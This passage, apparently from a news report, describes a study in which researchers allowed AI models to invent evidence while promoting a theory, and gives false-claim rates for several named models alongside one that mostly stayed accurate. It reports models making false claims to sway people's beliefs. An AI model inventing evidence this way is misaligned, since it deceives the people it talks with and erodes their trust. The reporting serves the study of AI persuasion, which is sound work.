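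In the fourth study, the researchers gave newer models permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly complied when told to promote a theory, and between 41% and 89% of their claims were false. GPT-5.2 argued for the theory in 21% of conversations, 3.6% of its claims were false, and people's belief in the theory fell by 14 points on average. The researchers had not told GPT-5.2 to be accurate, so this behavior must have come from how OpenAI built and trained it.
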